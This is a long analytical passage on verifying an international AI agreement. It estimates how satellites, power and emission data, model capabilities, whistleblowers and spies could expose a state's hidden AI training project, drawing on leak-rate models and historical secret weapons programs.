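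National electricity totals wouldn't reveal the site or its power supply. A draw of 150 MW is about one part in 8,000 of China's average output and one part in 220 of Britain's, based on Epoch AI's figures for electricity generation. A British grid operator might notice that much in its accounts, but an outsider probably wouldn't.

The state can avoid leaving a record with a utility by generating its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively straightforward at any scale, and they expect it to look less unusual as commercial data centers do the same. But the generators and their fuel supply could also reveal the site. At 40 percent efficiency, generating 150 MW takes roughly 850,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day, which requires a pipeline. Even generating 10 MW from diesel takes about 60,000 liters a day, or two large tanker trucks, throughout the run.

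Opponents of xAI's Colossus site used aerial photographs as evidence. In spring 2025, a specially commissioned flight photographed 35 gas turbines there, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15 temporary ones. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. 404 Media reported that xAI put turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, so an analyst who looked only at the data halls would have missed part of the power supply.

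Permits and purchase records are another source of evidence. American data centers normally need air-quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and the permits list the generators' number and power. A government building in secret could exempt itself from permits, but it would have more trouble controlling what foreign suppliers disclose. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and that suppliers' public statements and private records could reveal a hidden site. An order for large transformers doesn't prove anything by itself, since any factory might need them. If there were also an order for liquid-cooling equipment and no declared data center at the delivery address, that would justify checking the address by satellite.

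### A worked case under water

The seabed is an extreme test of these methods, because the water hides the machines and carries away their heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW. It assumes 75 to 100 sealed pods of about 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares and connected to the shore by cable. Nobody has verified a fully submerged pod that powerful. Microsoft's best-known experiment, which ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 240 kW.

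Satellites would probably miss the heat. The temperature rise is roughly

Δ*T* = *P* / (*c* · *v* · *w* · *h*),

where *P* is the heat released per second, *c* the heat capacity of a cubic meter of water, *v* the speed of the current, *w* the width of the cluster and *h* the depth over which the water mixes. For 200 MW, a width of 100 meters and a mixing depth of 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the rise to 0.3°C. That is at the low end of the natural variation in surface temperature, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a lake or sheltered inlet, where the water hardly moves, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4°C, and a site there would be much easier to detect.

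Sound travels further, but its source is hard to identify. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of their power supply, but ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up a transformer's hum, which in most cases means inside the target state's territorial waters.

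Building the site is much harder to hide. Teague and colleagues estimate that perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. These ships normally broadcast their position by transponder, and radar satellites can spot a ship whose transponder is off. The pods would come from shipyards able to make large pressure vessels, and satellites can watch those too. None of this monitoring helps if the state lays its cable before the monitoring starts.

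The site would also need repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Servers in Microsoft's sealed underwater pod failed an eighth as often as servers on land, but Teague and colleagues don't expect the same improvement for optical connections, which technicians often fix by hand. The operator would have to send ships repeatedly or install a lot of spare equipment.

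Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible but a poor choice for a violator, and that a verifier would be much more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance than in normal operation. They worry more about land sites that are underground or look like ordinary industry, because deliveries and staff attract less attention there and technicians can reach the machines. This comparison is less certain than their findings on underwater sites, because they calculated the heat and noise of an underwater site but made no similar estimates for one on land.

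### Underground and disguised sites

Intelligence agencies already have methods of detecting underground construction, as Scher and Thiergart note, though public sources don't show how well they work. Once a site is running, its compressors and fans cause vibrations that seismic sensors can pick up. Koopmanschap and Barten regard seismic sensing as a way to confirm suspicions about a site rather than to search for one, because the sensors must be nearby and damping might suppress the signal.

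Excavation for a large underground site is hard to overlook. If floor area scales with the number of chips, 100,000 H100s would need about 20,000 square meters, ten times as much as 10,000 would. A hall that size and five meters high would require removing 100,000 cubic meters of rock. Using an existing mine would avoid most of that digging, but the site would still have to release 150 MW of heat at the surface or into water. Putting the chips underground therefore hides the building better than the cooling.

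A disguised industrial site may be harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on spotting cooling equipment too large for its building, which does not help if the building is large and its declared business also produces heat. The factory and its electricity bill would then both look plausible. Analysts could still check whether deliveries and output matched the declared business, but they would need a visit to be certain. Baker and colleagues therefore expect satellite images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest adopting the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of having inspectors compare buildings with their design plans, which could reveal a hidden room inside a declared data center.

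### How long construction takes

The faster a data center is built, the less time a verifier has to notice it. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. The developer of Stargate Abilene planned to reach 1.2 GW two years after starting construction, and xAI reportedly built the first Colossus cluster in 122 days. The Federation of American Scientists says data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Khazna's 100 MW data center in Ajman is closer in size to a hidden project. Khazna first promised to complete it within 15 months, then postponed the first phase to December 2026, 26 months after the announced start.

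The last months before a data center starts operating are the most revealing. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between when the roof is finished and when the machines start running, and longer if it sees no cooling or power equipment. Cooling units can appear even earlier. At Lake Mariner, 17 were on the roof of a building whose shell was still under construction. A verifier that photographed every large new roof in high resolution once a month would therefore probably have several chances to see the cooling equipment before training started.

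At the detection rate of 0.24 per year from the earlier example, a site that took two years to build would face a 38 percent chance of detection, and one that took 122 days would face 8 percent. The real difference is probably smaller, because rushed construction needs more workers and trucks at once, and Abilene had about 3,000 people on site in July 2025. Reusing an existing building could remove much of the construction stage.

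### One chance of detection or two

In the worked example, construction and power provisioning are separate stages, with detection chances of 30 and 25 percent. If the stages are independent, the verifier detects 47.5 percent of projects during at least one of them. That figure is probably too high, because the same satellite image shows the cooling equipment, the generators and the substation, so analysts who have dismissed the building as a factory will also assume the substation serves a factory.

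Utility records could give a verifier a second chance to find a site that visual detection misses. Koopmanschap and Barten describe visual detection and power monitoring as independent, since a building that looks normal may still have an abnormal load. But a government that is breaking the agreement can withhold or falsify the records. If the site uses on-site generators, the verifier has to rely on images again, with fuel deliveries as the main additional sign.

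It therefore seems best to count two chances of detection where a verifier can inspect utility records and little more than one where it can't. Dropping the power stage would lower the chance of detection by the end of the training run from 66 to 55 percent in that example, even before allowing for well-hidden projects. The 30 percent chance of detection during construction also needs adjusting for the size of the site. It looks too low for an undisguised site of 100,000 H100s and too high for almost any site of 1,000. Nobody has measured the chance for a disguised site of 10,000 to 100,000.

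The exercise proposed earlier, in which analysts search for sites whose locations the organizers already know, could supply the missing figure. In a first round, the analysts would get satellite images but no news reports, permits or company announcements. Their results would show how much of Epoch AI's success depends on tips. The search area should include cryptocurrency mines, smelters and cold-storage warehouses so that the test also measures false alarms.

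The second round would need sites that somebody had tried to disguise. Building a 10 MW site for this purpose would cost about $120 million, at Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for everything except the computing hardware, which simple electric heaters could replace. It would be cheaper to pay companies that were about to build ordinary data centers to change the buildings' appearance. If analysts found 15 of 30 such sites, the true detection rate would probably be between 33 and 67 percent, which is a wide range but far better than what exists now. The organizers should also record when the analysts first suspected each site, because a verifier that recognizes a data center only after a year of operation may be too late to stop the training run.

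## Whether running the machines or using the model gives it away

A data center that looks like a factory from above still has to run for weeks or months, during which it gives off heat, draws constant power, moves data between machines and needs repairs. Much of this involves the same cooling equipment and power supply that analysts have already overlooked, so running the site helps the verifier only where it produces new evidence. If the state later uses the model, other governments may also notice the model's capabilities.

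### Heat and exhaust

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, because chips produce so much heat. But ordinary thermal images are too coarse. Landsat 8's have a resolution of 100 meters, according to Teague and colleagues, so a building with 10,000 H100s would fill about a fifth of one pixel. Sharper commercial images exist, but someone must first decide which building to look at.

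*The data heat island effect*, a March 2026 preprint by Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, seemed to offer a way around this. It compared land temperatures around thousands of data centers before and after they opened, and reported an average rise of 2°C when a center started operating and a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometers away. If the computers' heat caused the warming, NASA data with 500-meter pixels would be enough to spot a running data center.

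Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, disputes that the computers cause the warming. He points out that most of these data centers are small, around 10 to 20 MW, and argues that concrete roofs and car parks warmed by the sun are enough to explain the rise. A rough calculation also suggests that the computers produce too little heat. Ground that is 1°C warmer radiates about 5 more watts per square meter, so keeping everything within 4.5 kilometers that much warmer would take about 340 MW, more than twenty times the heat from a 15 MW site. But his explanation doesn't account for the timing, because builders finish roofs and car parks before a center opens, while Marinoni and colleagues found a jump at the opening date. Comparing the sites with new warehouses of the same size would help show whether the computers matter. If the warehouses warmed their surroundings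 just as much, the effect would be useless for finding chips.

Exhaust is better evidence that a site is running, at least if the site is very large and burns gas. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied the gas turbines that power Colossus 2. They used a NASA instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the contiguous United States every hour. Single images were too noisy, so they rotated the images to line up with the wind and averaged them over two-week periods. The turbines started running in late 2025, and a plume first appeared in the December data. Emissions rose more slowly than the number of turbines installed, which suggests that the method detected actual operation rather than installation.

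Emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour after February 2026, about 19 times the level implied by the permit for the plant's permanent turbines. At the permitted level, the method would have detected nothing. A smaller plant would also be hard to detect. Gauld and colleagues estimate that turbines without the required pollution controls emit about 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, so a 150 MW site using them would emit about 140 kilograms an hour, while the typical error of a two-week estimate is 213 kilograms an hour. If the errors were independent, an analyst would need to average four or five months of data to reduce the error to half the site's emissions.

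They also knew exactly where to look. A national search would turn up power stations and factories as well, and a site powered by the grid or a nuclear reactor has no exhaust of its own. Scher and Thiergart mention that American naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts for a training run, though it would be difficult.

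All these signs weaken as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which computation per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. If that trend holds, a cluster of the same speed would need about a quarter of the power after three years.

### Load and network traffic

A steady power load doesn't identify an AI site, especially a small one. Based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centers draw at least 1 MW, the power that 1,000 H100-equivalents need.

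Training might leave a more distinctive pattern in the site's power use. In the usual kind of large run, one fault stops every chip until the whole system restarts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that with that many GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100, a fault occurs about every 18 minutes and a restart takes up to 10 minutes. Power use should therefore drop and recover dozens of times a day, which would be odd for a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. But a verifier would need frequent meter readings to see this pattern, and it may not last, because the same paper describes software that keeps most of the cluster working while one part restarts.

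Network traffic reveals even less if the whole run takes place at one site. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but Koopmanschap and Barten explain that they do so over the internal network. The outside connection carries only occasional transfers, such as training data and software updates, and a careful operator can keep even those from revealing the project.

A project spread over several sites has to send updates between them. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its early Gemini models across multiple data centers. If a model has 405 billion weights, like the largest Llama 3, and each site sends a two-byte update for every weight after every 20-second training step, each site would send about 320 gigabits per second. Encryption would hide the content of this traffic but not its volume. But researchers have developed training methods that synchronize less often. At one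 exchange per 100 steps, the average falls to about 3 gigabits per second, which would be much harder to tell from ordinary business traffic.

### Faults and repairs

The 2024 Llama 3 run mentioned earlier had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run needed significant manual intervention only three times, and software handled the other interruptions. Frequent interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean large repair crews on site. Technicians may still have replaced many broken parts later, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many.

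Newer figures are mixed. Salpekar and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 run had 3.8, so the interruption rate seems to have fallen by about 40 percent. But one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs would be 6.4 a day per 1,000 servers, which suggests that very large clusters may still be much less reliable.

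A far higher figure for the Chinese company ByteDance is probably misleading. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes about 44,000 failures in three months to a system with 9,600 GPUs, but also says that the system spent 97 percent of its time training productively. Each failure would then have taken up only about five seconds of training time on average, so the count probably includes failures in many other jobs.

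Repairs need few deliveries. GPU problems caused 58.7 percent of the unexpected interruptions to the Llama 3 training run, or about 246. Even if every one had required a new chip, Meta would have replaced fewer than five a day. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 28 a day, few enough to fit in a van. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment used to operate data centers. This might expose an unexplained buyer of network parts, but ordinary data centers buy the same things. Replacing chips would be a bigger problem if the verifier tracked all new production, because the project would have to draw on its hidden stock. At this rate, it would use up 10 percent of its chips in a year.

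Faults may help the verifier mainly by slowing the project down. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that conventional training on 100,000 GPUs would make progress only 44 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent with their software. A run to 10²⁷ FLOP that would take ten months without interruptions would take almost two years at 44 percent and about a year at 80 percent. The technicians who keep the project running are more likely to expose the site by talking about it than by driving to work.

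Nobody has measured how likely operation is to expose a hidden site. Leaving out detection through staff and spies, a reasonable guess is 5 to 10 percent for a site of 100,000 H100s that has escaped notice so far, and close to zero for a site of 10,000 or fewer. The 20 percent used for operation in the earlier worked example is therefore too high unless most of it comes from staff and spies. Lowering it to 5 percent reduces the chance of detection by the end of the run from 66 to 60 percent.

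A test would be fairly cheap. Data center operators could privately tell the organizers when they switched on new sites, and analysts would try to work out those dates from thermal images, exhaust measurements and power data. The sample should include finished buildings that were still idle. Operators could also publish how many parts they replace and how often technicians visit, which would help a verifier more than another count of interruptions.

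### What the model's abilities could reveal

There is very little published evidence on whether using a model would expose the project behind it. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the methods that eight proposals give for finding hidden sites. The categories range from satellites to whistleblower protections, and none covers inferring a hidden project from what a state's AI can do.

In extreme cases, others could plausibly infer a hidden AI project from how its model is used. Scher and Thiergart cite a description of the most demanding state cyber operations as the work of about 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. They suggest that with expert-level AI, such an operation might look more like the work of 100,000 AIs. Others would want an explanation if a state with a modest cyber agency suddenly ran dozens of these operations at once, or if it produced a burst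 of weapons designs or scientific results far beyond what its known laboratories could produce.

Better algorithms are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out when a model shows an unexpected ability. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability. At that rate, a state that kept to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but was two years ahead in algorithms could match a model that would otherwise take about 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching one that would otherwise take 10²⁷ FLOP would require a lead of more than six years. So if analysts can estimate how much computation an unexpected ability normally takes, the ability is weak evidence of a tenfold breach but much stronger evidence of a thousandfold one.

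The state might also have stolen another developer's model, in which case it didn't need a training run. If investigators had access to both models, they could check whether both make the same unusual mistakes, but they might see only the results of an attack, not the model's answers. Or the state might have rented chips from a foreign cloud company. That could break the agreement too, but the evidence would be in the cloud company's customer records, so a search of the state's own territory would find nothing.

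Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival has a hidden project. It then sees a series of cyberattacks that would have a 50 percent chance of occurring if the project existed and a 10 percent chance if it didn't. The chance that the project exists rises to 36 percent. If investigators can rule out theft and foreign clouds, and this lowers the chance of seeing such attacks without a project from 10 percent to 3 percent, the chance that the project exists rises to 65 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the verifier's confidence depends on ruling out other explanations. Even at 65 percent, the verifier wouldn't know where to inspect.

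A model that the state offers openly is easier to investigate, because inspectors can make two checks that don't work on a model it keeps to itself. The first is to trace the model to a declared training run. Baker and colleagues want verifiers to be able to check that a declared model and its outputs came from the computation its developer claims. If the state couldn't show which declared run produced the model, inspectors would have a specific discrepancy to pursue. The second is to compare the amount of use with the number of declared chips. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes about two operations per weight, so 10,000 declared H100s at 40 percent of peak speed could produce at most about 430 billion tokens a day from a model with 405 billion weights. A service that produced several times as many would need more chips than the state had declared.

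### Use during development and afterwards

Whether use of the model exposes the project before training finishes depends on the project's aim. A state that wants a single model has little reason to use a half-trained version, which would be weaker than the finished one and might expose the project. If its training run lasts a few months, the chance of detecting the project this way in time is therefore close to zero.

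A project that aims at superintelligence over many years would produce a series of models along the way, and its government might be tempted to use them for espionage or cyberattacks. If the government did so in the third year of a ten-year project, other governments would have time to investigate. But the project could instead use each model only to help develop the next, and outsiders might then notice nothing until progress was already very fast.

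Detection after the state has its model can still lead to punishment, but it is a weaker deterrent because the state keeps what it gained. In the earlier example, where governments always act and the punishment is three times as large as the gain, the chance of timely detection had to reach 25 percent to deter the state. If detection comes only afterwards, the chance must reach 33 percent. If the punishment is smaller than the gain, even certain detection afterwards doesn't deter the state. A state with a powerful new model may also be harder to punish.

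No evidence supports the 30 percent used for model use in the worked example. An experiment could at least test whether analysts can recognize an excessive training run from a model's abilities. The analysts would get access to unfamiliar models, some trained within a limit using the latest algorithms, some trained to imitate another developer's model, and some trained well over the limit. They would then estimate how much computation was used to train each one. If their estimates were often wrong by a factor of ten or more, a verifier could rely on this method only to detect the largest breaches.

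## Whether people or spies would reveal it

An engineer who helps train a secret model knows what the building is for, which a satellite image can't show. Insiders can also talk at any time, whereas a cooling tower can expose a project only after the tower is built. An official at the first planning meeting can warn a foreign government before the state has set aside any chips.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know about the project and the number of years they have to keep it secret. If each person has the same small chance of talking each year, a secret kept by 1,000 people for four years is about as likely to leak as one kept by 4,000 people for one year.

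### How a secret gets out

Some insiders come forward on their own. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have little to lose and a lot to gain by leaving. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies his idea to Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. Snowden stood to lose a lot, but the rewards turned out to be greater. Governments can change what insiders stand to lose or gain. The state running the project can watch its staff and threaten their families, while a verifier can offer asylum, money and a safe way to report.

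Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective and have strong precedent, but Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear. The precedent in nuclear arms control is partly informal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that some agreements give international inspectors wide authority to interview people in a state's nuclear program, but that national intelligence agencies share what their own sources tell them voluntarily and inconsistently.

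Other insiders work for a foreign intelligence service. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes two of the most important Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs was a communist who had fled Nazi Germany. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, approached a Soviet representative in New York because he didn't want the Soviet Union to face nuclear blackmail. The project needed so many talented people during a world war that it couldn't be selective. A hidden AI project might have the same problem, since few people can train a large model. Future spies in AI projects might also act out of nationalism, for money, or because they believe in sharing software openly.

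Intercepted messages can also expose a project, but perhaps years late. Soviet cables from the spring of 1945 contained information from Hall and Fuchs about uranium enrichment. British and American intelligence did not identify Fuchs from decrypted cables until 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. They did so by matching two cover names with his background and movements.

A drop in publishing can also be a clue to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work on a bomb. The same check would be harder for AI, because leading companies already leave much of their research unpublished. Suppose 5,000 people in a country could do frontier research, and about 250 of them stop publishing each year for ordinary reasons, give or take 15. A secret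 project that recruited another 20 probably wouldn't raise the total noticeably. One that recruited another 100 would, but investigators would still have to work out which of the 350 had joined it.

### A model of how fast secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to turn staff numbers and years into a chance of exposure. His aim was to test claims such as a faked Moon landing. He assumes that each conspirator has the same yearly chance *p* of exposing the secret, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. As in the earlier model of collusion among data center providers, the chance of at least one leak among *N* conspirators in a given year is

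*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

Grimes uses *φ* as the hazard rate, so the chance of exposure by time *t* is

*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−∫*φ* d*t*).

The original paper used *t* times *φ* instead of the integral, which is correct only if the number of conspirators stays constant. When conspirators died off, the formula could give a cumulative chance of exposure that fell over time, which is impossible because nobody can take back a leak. The economist Richard Tol complained in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that statisticians had published models with time-varying probabilities as early as 1972. Grimes added the integral about a month later in *Correction* (2016). The results for a constant number of conspirators didn't change.

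Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each became public.

| Secret | People Grimes counts | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld syphilis treatment from Black men | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
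| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He uses the lowest rate in his own calculations, to be generous to the conspirators. At that rate, a hidden AI project with 5,000 people has about an 8 percent chance of exposure over four years, compared with 94 percent at the FBI rate.

| Hidden project | At 4.1 per million | At 245 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people for one year | 0.1% | 5% |
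| 1,000 people for two years | 1% | 35% |
| 5,000 people for four years | 8% | 94% |
| 5,000 people for ten years | 18% | more than 99% |

These figures assume that nobody joins or leaves. If a fifth of the staff left each year and new people replaced them, 8,000 people would know the secret by the fourth year. Counting former employees raises the 8 percent to 10 percent.

The formula also understates the risk when many people are likely to talk, because *φ* can't exceed one leak a year however many conspirators there are. Adding up their individual rates instead would raise the 94 percent to 99 percent but leave the 8 percent almost unchanged.

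### Why these rates may not fit a hidden AI project

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only conspiracies that somebody exposed. Nobody knows how many others stayed secret, so the true rate could be much lower. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks he more than offset it by deliberately overestimating how many people knew.

The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, while Snowden had to smuggle out documents at great personal risk. Even a single case gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If exposure happens at random, a secret that lasts six years is consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a rate from about 4 percent of Grimes's estimate to five times that estimate. That uncertainty alone would widen the 8 percent figure to a range from 0.3 to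 roughly 35 percent.

Another problem is deciding who counts as a conspirator, because a builder who thinks he is working on an ordinary data center has less to reveal than a researcher who sees the training logs. The 30,000 people in the NSA case are the agency's entire staff, and most of them probably didn't know about the program. If only 300 did, the rate per informed person is about 410 per million, a hundred times higher. For a hidden AI project with 5,000 people, using the higher rate makes no difference if one in a hundred of them also know what they are working on. But if 500 of them know, the chance of exposure over four years is 52 percent.

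Grimes assumes that any leak ends the secret, but Hagen's examples contradict this. In 2006, Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. None of them had much effect. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he brought proof.

A foreign intelligence service can be easier to convince than the public because it can follow up a rumor with its own satellites and agents, so a leak that newspapers would ignore might be enough. Grimes's model also leaves out discovery by outsiders. Both are reasons to expect a higher rate for a hidden AI project than for a domestic scandal. But Snowden, Klein and Drake lived in a country with a free press, and the rate may be lower in a country without one. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable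 nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reused the lowest rate from 2016 without adding any new cases.

### What happened to earlier secret programs

Secret weapons programs are more relevant evidence, because governments ran them and foreign intelligence services looked for them. Many of the dates below are approximate, because it is often unclear when a program started and foreign governments rarely disclose when they first suspected it.

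| Program | Start | First detection | Stage reached by then | What revealed it | Before completion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | By 1943, by the Soviet Union | Research and early construction | Soviet agents | Yes, by about two years |
| Biopreparat, Soviet biological weapons | About 1974 | 1989 | Full operation | Defector Vladimir Pasechnik | No |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | Partly operating | A defector, then inspectors | Yes, but only after a war |
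| Natanz, Iranian enrichment plant | About 2000 | 2002 or earlier | Under construction | An exile group, and possibly foreign intelligence before it | Yes |
| Fordow, Iranian enrichment plant | About 2006 | 2009 or earlier | Under construction | Western intelligence, sources mostly undisclosed | Yes |
| Al Kibar, Syrian reactor | About 2001 | 2007, with earlier suspicions | Nearly complete | Photographs of the interior, obtained by Israel | Yes, narrowly |
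| Yongbyon, North Korean enrichment plant | About 2009 | 2010 | Apparently complete | North Korea showed it to American visitors | No |

"Detection" means different things in different rows. Western governments suspected a Soviet biological weapons program well before 1989, particularly after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Pasechnik revealed how large Biopreparat was. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium, years before anyone outside the country saw the plant at Yongbyon. Before the 1991 Gulf War, foreign governments knew about some of Iraq's purchases of centrifuge parts but missed its larger effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets.

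Human sources were important in at least four of the seven cases, which supports Scher and Thiergart's confidence in people as a source of evidence. But most of these sources acted alone or through a foreign service, not through a formal whistleblower program, so the cases provide less evidence about whether setting up a reporting scheme would produce more of them.

The two largest programs had very different leak rates. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Six spies among 100,000 people over three years would be 20 per million per year, about five times Grimes's lowest rate. Common estimates put Biopreparat's staff at around 30,000. If Pasechnik was the first to reveal the program after 15 years, the rate was roughly two per million per year. The Soviet Union had sympathizers among American scientists, while Soviet biologists lived in a closed society and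 could seldom travel. The Manhattan Project also remained largely hidden from Germany and Japan, so the chance of detection depends on both which foreign government is looking and how many people know.

The seven programs ran for a total of about 37 years between the start dates in the table and their detection, which is about 0.19 detections per year. If that rate were constant, the chance of detection would be 9 percent within six months, 17 percent within a year and 53 percent within four years. These figures cover every method of detection, including satellites and North Korea's decision to show its plant.

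These estimates are probably too high, because the table leaves out programs that nobody ever found. If there were two such programs, each undetected for 20 years, the rate would fall to 0.09 per year and the four-year chance to 30 percent. However, the table also leaves out some programs that spies helped to stop early. The CIA recruited Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official in Taiwan's nuclear program, who left for the United States in January 1988. American pressure then ended the program before it had built a bomb. Historians pay more attention to programs that got further, so a list of famous cases may miss others like Taiwan's.

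### How an AI project compares with a nuclear one

A hidden AI project could have a much smaller staff than the Manhattan Project. Construction may take thousands of people, but many builders wouldn't need to know what the site was for. Only the planners, the researchers and some of the technicians would have to know. If 200 of them worked for a year, that would be less than a thousandth of the Manhattan Project's person-years. The researchers would be hard to replace, though, and foreign intelligence services may already know many of them by name.

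Nuclear materials are easier to recognize than chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and that inspectors can find unexplained particles of them by wiping surfaces with a cloth. An AI chip leaves no such trace once the operator removes it, and the same chip could have been used for legal work in a declared data center, so an informant may have to provide more of the proof.

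A large AI site may be easier to find than a centrifuge plant of the same military importance because it uses more power. A centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on well under 1 MW, whereas 10,000 H100s need at least 10 MW. Fordow's builders could put their centrifuge plant inside a mountain without having to get rid of so much heat. Foreign intelligence would therefore depend less on insiders to find the AI site.

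A hidden AI project would have to stay secret for less time than past secret programs did. Iraq had worked on enrichment for about nine years when the war exposed it, and Syria's reactor took about six years to build. A training run may last only a few months. Even a project that needed two years of preparation would give its staff much less time to change their minds than Biopreparat's staff had.

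However, an AI insider could carry out better evidence than most nuclear insiders could. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, while training logs, a list of chip serial numbers and photographs of the racks would fit on a memory card. The serial numbers would be especially useful, because a verifier could compare them with a manufacturer's records without revealing the insider's identity.

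### Whether AI makes spies more useful

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that intelligence from human sources will become more important as AI improves. Thomas Mulligan works at the RAND Corporation and once recruited and ran foreign agents as a CIA case officer. The views are his own, not the CIA's.

He has three main reasons. The first is that AI will make technical methods, such as analyzing satellite images, cheap and widely available. These methods will then give a country less of an advantage over its rivals, while human sources will remain hard to acquire. This matters less for verification than for ordinary espionage, because a verifier can use a good satellite image even if other governments have it too.

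His second reason is disinformation, which applies more directly to a hidden data center. Mulligan imagines a state that uses AI to generate ten fake telephone calls for every real one of interest to foreign intelligence. An agent inside could identify the real calls without knowing what was said in them. A government hiding a data center could similarly invent messages about sites that don't exist, and an informant could save the verifier from looking for them.

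AI may make electronic messages less secure, but agents and their handlers could still leave packages for each other in agreed places or meet briefly in person. An informant in a hidden project would need a method like these, since sending an email could be fatal.

These reasons concern how valuable a human source is, not how likely a spy agency is to get one. Mulligan expects AI to make recruitment harder in some ways. Cameras, small drones and facial recognition software could follow a known case officer all day and check everyone the officer passed. A security service could also investigate everything the officer dropped, even a paper cup, which it can't do for everyone. Mulligan also concedes that human intelligence loses value as fewer people have access to secrets. If AI did most of a hidden project's research, there would be fewer people to recruit.

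AI might also help a spy agency find recruits. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a think tank's proposal for AI-assisted espionage, describes software that identifies more potential agents, builds profiles of them and makes the first approach online. If each person approached had an independent 3 percent chance of agreeing, a figure invented for illustration, approaching 20 people would give a 46 percent chance of at least one recruit, and approaching 40 would give 70 percent. An online approach may well have a lower chance of success. Each person approached could also report it to the project's security staff.

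Mulligan thinks many AI workers are conflicted about their work, and that some care more about AI's danger to humanity than about which country wins. Such a person might be willing to expose a project that broke an agreement meant to reduce that danger. But a case officer who doesn't understand AI may miss the significance of a remark about chip-making equipment or export controls, so Mulligan recommends basic AI training for all case officers.

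### False tips

Human sources can also be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi informant in Germany code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that didn't exist, and the United States used his account to argue for war. Mulligan expects AI to make such fabrications easier, since an informant can now use it to generate a consistent story with supporting documents and photographs.

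A second source helps if it is independent. Soviet intelligence received the American plutonium bomb design from two spies, which reassured the scientists who had to build the bomb that the FBI hadn't planted the design. Physical and paper records can serve the same purpose. After Israel destroyed the building at Al Kibar, Syria said it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. But the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria's atomic energy agency, which had ordered the barite, stopped the deliveries after the attack.

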